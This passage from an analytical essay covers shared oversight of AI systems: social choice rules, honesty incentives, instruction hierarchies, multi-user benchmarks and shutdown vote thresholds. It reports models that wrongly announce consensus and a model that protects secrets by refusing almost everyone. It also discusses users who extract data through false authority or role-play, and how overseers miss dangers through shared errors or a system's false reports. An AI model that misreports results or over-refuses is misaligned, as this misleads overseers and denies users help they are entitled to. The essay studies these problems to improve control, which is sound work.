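This reply is good enough for a cake, which affects only Alice and Bob, but it is weaker for an AI system that could harm people who never signed the contract. If two overseers each accept a dangerous plan because each expects to benefit, their agreement shouldn't reassure the public.

The narrower rules have problems too. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the 2004 rule can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled their private information. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a rule from Danan and colleagues that respects unanimous preferences when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. This would suit the electricity companies when they all want to prevent a regional blackout and favour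 the same precaution, but disagree about which fault is most likely.

Overseers could avoid some bad bets by exchanging evidence before they sign. Critch and Russell's theorem assumes that the overseers know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Critch suggests that a party with useful evidence might trade it for more weight. Critch and Krueger worry that if systems can find agreeable plans without settling factual disputes, people will have less reason to seek the truth. A plan that settles bets partly counters this, because anyone who expects to lose influence through bad forecasts has a reason to check their beliefs before signing.

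### Getting honest answers

All these methods require information about what people want and believe, and people may lie about both. Suppose a system must choose one of three plans. Alice values them at 6, 4 and 0, and Bob at 0, 4 and 6. If both are honest, the system picks the second plan, which has the highest total, and each gets 4. If Alice instead claims to value the plans at 10, 0 and 0, the totals become 10, 4 and 6. The system picks her favourite, and she gets 6. Bob has the same incentive. If both exaggerate, the first and third plans tie at 10, and a coin toss between them gives each person an average of 3, less than the 4 they would have got by being honest.

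In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that this problem is very general. If there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences among them, every procedure that doesn't use chance either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes leaves someone without a strategy that is best whatever the others do. In 1978 he proved an almost as restrictive result for procedures that use chance. They can always give everyone such a strategy only if they pick at random among rules that each either choose between two fixed outcomes or let one person choose.

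A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction avoids the theorem by using money. It assumes that, for each person, money simply adds to the value of whichever plan wins. Each participant pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others. With the values above in millions of dollars, the middle plan wins if Alice is honest. Bob gets 4 instead of the 6 he would have had without her, so she pays 2 and is left with a net value of 2. If she exaggerates and gets her favourite plan, Bob gets nothing, so she pays 6 and is left with a net value of 0.

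Critch and Krueger take these auctions as a model because honest bidders don't regret their bids, and they want stakeholders to have equally little reason to regret telling an AI system what they think. They suggest that stakeholders might also confide in the system privately, if they trust it not to reveal or exploit what they say. Payments are harder to arrange, because governments can't easily put a price on a military risk and richer stakeholders could outbid poorer ones on every question.

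In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues look for a way to encourage honesty without payments. In their model, several people first do some work for themselves while a robot watches. The robot infers their preferences and acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. People can mislead the robot by pretending to like something more than they do, and if it uses a common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the best way to mislead it.

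But misleading work also harms the person who does it. In the simplest case, each person makes one choice and the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Let β be how much people care about the results of their own work relative to the results of the robot's. Someone who makes a misleading choice gives up at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, and can gain at most M from the robot. If β is greater than M, honesty is always best. Fickinger and colleagues call such arrangements *collegial*. They think this would have protected Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments within a day in 2016. If Tay had learned from people's work accounts, they argue, the pranksters would have had to give up some reward of their own to mislead it.

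Smaller values of β can help too. In a vote among three people on three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to vote strategically falls from a third when β is 0 to a ninth when β is 1. But in a simulated grid world, a strategic participant became honest only when β exceeded 100. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in an earlier paper with the same main title that the more often the robot acts, the less people's own work matters to them. So collegial arrangements may suit a robot that helps with a small part of a job, but they offer little protection when a powerful system does nearly everything.

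### Drawing on social choice theory

Harsanyi's weights, Gibbard's theorem and truthful auctions all belong to social choice theory or its close relatives. Critch and Krueger's chapter on multi/single delegation uses some of these tools without naming the field. Critch and Russell explicitly call for work on "machine implementable social choice theory" and suspect that fairly easy results remain to be found there, since their own proof needed only basic mathematics.

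In his 2020 post on research areas, Critch places *computational social choice*, the study of algorithms for group decisions, under multi/single delegation. He rates its helpfulness to existential safety at 7 out of 10, compared with 6 for fairness in machine learning and 1 for learning one person's preferences. Only interpretability and accountability score higher, with 8 each. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

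His main reason is political. He expects the public to demand that technology companies keep AI beneficial and controllable, and thinks companies will find it harder to call such demands impossible if researchers have already published ways to meet them. He opposes leaving these questions to future AI systems, because people who haven't studied them won't be able to check the answers. He also says current methods are far from adequate.

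Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, make the link formal by treating an AI system as a social choice function. The system f receives an input X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and produces an outcome Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Researchers can then test the system against the standards that social choice theorists apply to voting rules. One is *participation*, which requires that nobody end up worse off for having stated their preferences. To test for it, the electricity companies could replay a thousand past shortages with and without one company's stated preferences, and count how often stating them left that company worse off by its own standards. Researchers can also compare the outcome with what the system would have done if it had ignored everyone's preferences. If all the stakeholders prefer the outcome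 without their input, consulting them has done harm.

Some standards are too easy to meet. For example, *anonymity* requires the system to treat all stakeholders alike, and a system that ignores everybody satisfies it. Other standards conflict with the methods described above. Bachmann and colleagues test whether a system repeatedly disregards the same people over a long series of decisions, but a system that followed Critch and Russell's formula would repeatedly disregard a stakeholder who kept predicting badly. Bachmann and colleagues leave building practical benchmarks to later work.

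Conflicting preferences already matter in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds that two methods designed for people with diverse preferences both reward lying. With one of them, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

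They also used Gibbard's theorem and a related result to prove that, with k people, any method that removes every incentive to lie can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible total welfare. For the four electricity companies, that limit is a quarter.

To reduce the incentive to lie, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's preferences separately and using the median for each feature of the system's behaviour. If five people want settings of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, both the median and the average are 4. If the last person claims to want 100, the average jumps to 22.8 but the median stays at 4. The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Any remaining incentive to lie then shrinks as people provide more feedback, and the system's behaviour approaches the best possible as both the feedback and the number of people grow. The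 need for many people is a serious limitation for a committee, because the median of four companies' preferences can be far from their average, and more feedback can't close that gap.

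## Whose orders does a shared system follow, and who can stop it?

Developers of today's AI systems usually rank people by authority rather than weigh their preferences against one another. When two instructions conflict, the system should follow the one from the higher rank. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public rules for how the company's models should behave, starts with fixed rules that nobody can override. Below these are OpenAI's adjustable instructions, then those of developers, who build products on the models, then those of users, and finally defaults that a user can change just by implying a different wish. In OpenAI's examples, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb because a fixed rule forbids it, but it should generally agree to make fun of a user who asks, because the rule against abuse is only a default.

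OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 but kept the order of whose instructions take priority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. Claude should generally give most weight to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build on Claude, then to users, although a business can't turn Claude against its own users. A business can also give different users authority over different matters, such as a project's design or its budget.

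Ranking instructions by who gives them does little to resolve conflicts between parties of equal rank. Suppose the four electricity companies are all users of one system. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule for instructions of equal rank, a later message replaces an earlier one it contradicts, so a company that wanted factories to keep their power could get its way by sending its instruction last. If one company held the developer's account instead, it would outrank the other three. The companies would have to bargain over who gets which account before the system could be much use to them.

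### How well do models follow a ranking?

OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Serving several users adds another difficulty, because developers mostly train models on conversations with one person. The usual chat format has a single slot for "the user", so software for groups has to put everyone's messages into that slot with names attached.

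*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Muses-Bench, a benchmark of how models handle instructions from several users, and tests 26 models on it. In one test, simulated users with authority levels from 1 to 10 send the model conflicting requests. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model has to decide which requests should stand and carry them out exactly, including details such as a word limit. Nearly every model did worse when requests conflicted than when they were compatible. The share of instructions carried out correctly fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

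Another test puts the model in charge of confidential information, such as a salary database, which only some users may see. The others try to get it by claiming false authority or by role-playing. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1 over ten rounds of conversation, so passing a single check is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a long working relationship. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping users entitled to an answer. A cautious model can protect secrets by refusing nearly everyone, but that would serve an oversight committee poorly, because its members need the system's information to do their job.

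The last test, arranging a meeting, was the hardest. Participants reveal their availability gradually, and the model has to ask for any missing details. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. Some weaker models announced a consensus while a participant was still objecting.

Yang and colleagues tested compliance with explicit policies and left the general problem of combining preferences to future work. In the conflict test, the ranking they supplied determines the correct answer. Only the meeting test gives everyone equal weight, and it accepts any time that suits all the required participants. A model could get full marks without being able to divide scarce power among four equal companies. They call their fixed hierarchy a feature of the benchmark, not a recommendation. In real use, they want authority to come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent,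 and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

Developers can also have ordinary software handle the ranking instead of the model. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) surrounds the model with software that looks up each user's permissions before the model runs, gives each user a separate copy of the conversation so that one user can't slip instructions into another's, and checks every reply before sending it. In the Muses-Bench privacy tests, no protected information got through on any of four models. With a DeepSeek model, 6.8% of draft replies contained protected information, and the software blocked them all. Authorised users also got what they asked for more often, with the rate in the hardest setting rising from 59.7% to 98.9%.

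The perfect privacy score is partly due to how Fan and colleagues measured leaks. Both the software and the scoring look for listed words and numbers, so a reply that hinted at a salary without stating it would pass both. The approach also gives power to whoever maintains the list of permissions. If one electricity company's engineers could edit that list, the other three companies would have to trust those engineers not to abuse it.

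### Dividing control between stakeholders

Direction 25, shareable execution control, is meant to remove that kind of reliance by giving each stakeholder direct control over part of the system's operation. Critch and Krueger compare it to a hiring committee, which will usually reject a candidate if one member objects strongly enough, both because the objection may point to a problem for the whole company and because the committee wants to keep the objector.

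The main example in ARCHES has two institutes, Alpha and Beta, with a new AI technology. Alpha fears that Beta will use it recklessly, so it lets Beta restrict Alpha's use in return for a similar power over Beta's. Each gives up some freedom for protection from the other, which also weakens the motive to race. Suppose Alpha wants to let its system run a chemical laboratory unattended. Beta can insist on a human operator, knowing that Alpha can insist on the same if Beta wants to run one. The exchange works only if neither institute can secretly run a second copy that the other doesn't control.

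Critch and Krueger list several existing techniques that might make such arrangements enforceable. These techniques differ in whether they give one stakeholder a veto.

| Technique | What each stakeholder holds | Can one stakeholder block the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Several passwords | One password | Yes, if starting it takes all of them |
| Secure multi-party computation | A share of the secret data | Yes, if the method needs every party |
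| Splitting a trained model | Some of the model's parameters | Yes, until the others can rebuild that part |
| Federated control | One local unit | No |
| Federated learning | Its own training data | No, though it can withdraw its data |

Passwords are the simplest mechanism. If the system needs all four companies' passwords to start, any company can keep it switched off. But withholding a password doesn't stop a system that is already running. The companies could require fresh passwords every day, though then a member who fell ill might shut the system down by accident.

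*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate with data that none of them can see. Suppose three companies want to add two secret digits, 7 and 5. Someone splits the 7 into random shares of 3, 9 and 5, which add up to 17, and only the last digit counts. The shares of the 5 are 8, 1 and 6, which add up to 15. Any two shares of a secret reveal nothing about it. Each company adds its own two shares, which gives 11, 10 and 11. These total 32, which has the same last digit as 7 + 5 = 12. In principle, the companies could run an entire AI model this way, with its parameters as the secret. The calculation would stop if any company stopped taking part, so each would have a veto for as long as the system runs. Some versions need only a certain number of the parties to take part, so no single party has a veto.

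This is slow, because multiplying secrets requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large model performs an enormous number of multiplications. Martic and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, judged the overhead too high for training large neural networks. They proposed giving each party some of the trained model's parameters instead. A party that holds the rest might then train a replacement for the missing part, so they measured how much training this took in image classifiers and game-playing agents. The missing part was harder to replace in the game-playing agents. The difficulty also depended more on which parameters were missing than on how many, so two companies with equal numbers of parameters could hold very unequal vetoes. The technique suits models that are very expensive to train, and each veto weakens as computing gets cheaper.

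Federated methods divide work among participants without giving any of them a veto. In federated control, local units make their own decisions while working toward a common goal. In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. Critch and Krueger note that neither method gives individual participants any special power over the whole system.

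Current practice still falls short of shared control between rivals. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would require authorisation from two people. This protects against a single rogue employee but gives outsiders no say. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues (2025) presented a design, though not a finished chip, for adding a tamper-protected processor to AI chips. The processor would monitor how people used the chips and enforce rules that could change over time. If changing the rules took signatures from several governments, each could block a change, but this would not give any of them the power to stop the machine.

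### How many overseers should it take to stop the system?

Stakeholders who can share control of a system still have to decide how many of them must agree before they use it. Critch and Krueger mention that some systems might require every overseer to agree to a shutdown command, while others might let any one overseer issue it alone.

Suppose five overseers judge independently, and each notices a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe periods. If one vote is enough to stop the system, it keeps running through a danger only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The same kind of calculation gives the probabilities for the other rules.

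| Votes needed to stop the system | Real dangers caught | Safe periods interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 2.3% |
| 3 (a majority) | 83.7% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.003% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 16.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to stop a dangerous system works far worse than relying on a single overseer. The choice among the other voting rules depends on how common dangers are and how much harm an interruption does. Suppose one period in a thousand is dangerous. Over a million periods, requiring two votes to stop the system instead of three catches about 132 more dangers and causes about 21,000 more interruptions, or roughly 160 for each extra danger caught. Requiring one vote instead of two catches only 28 more dangers, with about 7,200 more interruptions for each. Almost anyone would accept that many interruptions to prevent extinction, but perhaps not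 to prevent a local power cut. If dangers were a thousand times rarer, going from two votes to one would cause some 7 million more interruptions for each extra danger caught.

Another problem with frequent false alarms is that overseers may look for ways around shutdowns. If one period in a thousand is dangerous, about 0.4% of shutdowns are justified under the one-vote rule, compared with 42% under majority rule. Critch and Krueger also worry that stakeholders will switch a system off so often that nobody finds it worth sharing.

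The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains the strength of the majority rule. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority of an odd-numbered group is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. With 25 overseers instead of five, a majority would catch about 98% of dangers. But if each voter is right less than half the time, a majority does worse than a single voter. When a danger is subtle and each overseer has only a 40% chance of noticing it, a majority of five would catch just 32% of such dangers. Under the one-vote rule, the five would still catch 92%. This matters for AI systems because most overseers may not recognise a new kind of failure.

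The assumption that overseers make errors independently is the weaker one. All five may read the same dashboard, rely on the same monitoring software or believe the same false report from the system. Suppose that in 20% of dangerous cases something hides the danger from everyone, and that in the rest each overseer notices it 87.5% of the time. Each overseer still catches 70% of dangers overall, but the one-vote rule now catches only 80%, down from 99.8%, and a majority catches 79%. Adding more overseers won't get either rule above 80%. Shared errors can also cause false alarms. If a faulty sensor convinces all five of a danger in 1% of safe periods, a majority will interrupt at least 1% of them, about nine times the original figure.

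An oversight committee might gain more from giving two members different instruments than from adding ten more members. Discussion lets members pool warning signs, but they can also talk one another out of a correct suspicion. To keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment, they could record their votes privately, discuss the evidence, and then vote again, with the first vote alone enough to trigger a pause.

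### Misusing the power to stop

The calculations assume that overseers veto only when they believe there is danger, but a veto is also useful to someone who sees none. During a heatwave, one electricity company could threaten to shut down the shared system unless its own district got more power. If a shutdown would black out the region, the other three might give in, and the company would get the extra power without using its veto. An outsider could make the same threat with a stolen password. If each of five overseers has a 1% chance a year of having their credentials stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that enough are stolen to trigger a shutdown is about 4.9% a year if it takes one vote and about 0.001% if it takes three.

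Critch and Krueger would give such access only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and would make it revocable if anyone suspects abuse or a security breach. They also see this problem as a general argument against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. For example, a region that can still route its electricity by hand has less to fear from a malicious shutdown, and overseers can shut down the AI system there on weaker suspicion.

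In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that an authorised person should always be able to halt a model in the middle of a task, The Next Web reported, and compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. His proposal resembles the one-vote rule, and it makes sense inside a company, where managers decide who is authorised and halting a task usually does little harm. Four rival companies would first have to agree on who is authorised, and halting an AI that runs a power grid in the middle of a task could itself cause a disaster.

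Revocable access also raises the question of who can revoke it. If three companies can cancel the fourth's access by majority vote, they can do so just as the fourth tries to stop the system, so its veto has no more force than an ordinary vote. If the fourth company must consent, the others cannot stop it from abusing its access. The companies could instead let any member pause the system at once, give the committee two days to decide by majority whether to restart it, and make any revocation apply only to later pauses. A blackmailer could then threaten at most two days of disruption. But a majority that had wrongly trusted the system before the pause might well restart it, particularly if the only new evidence came from the system's own logs.
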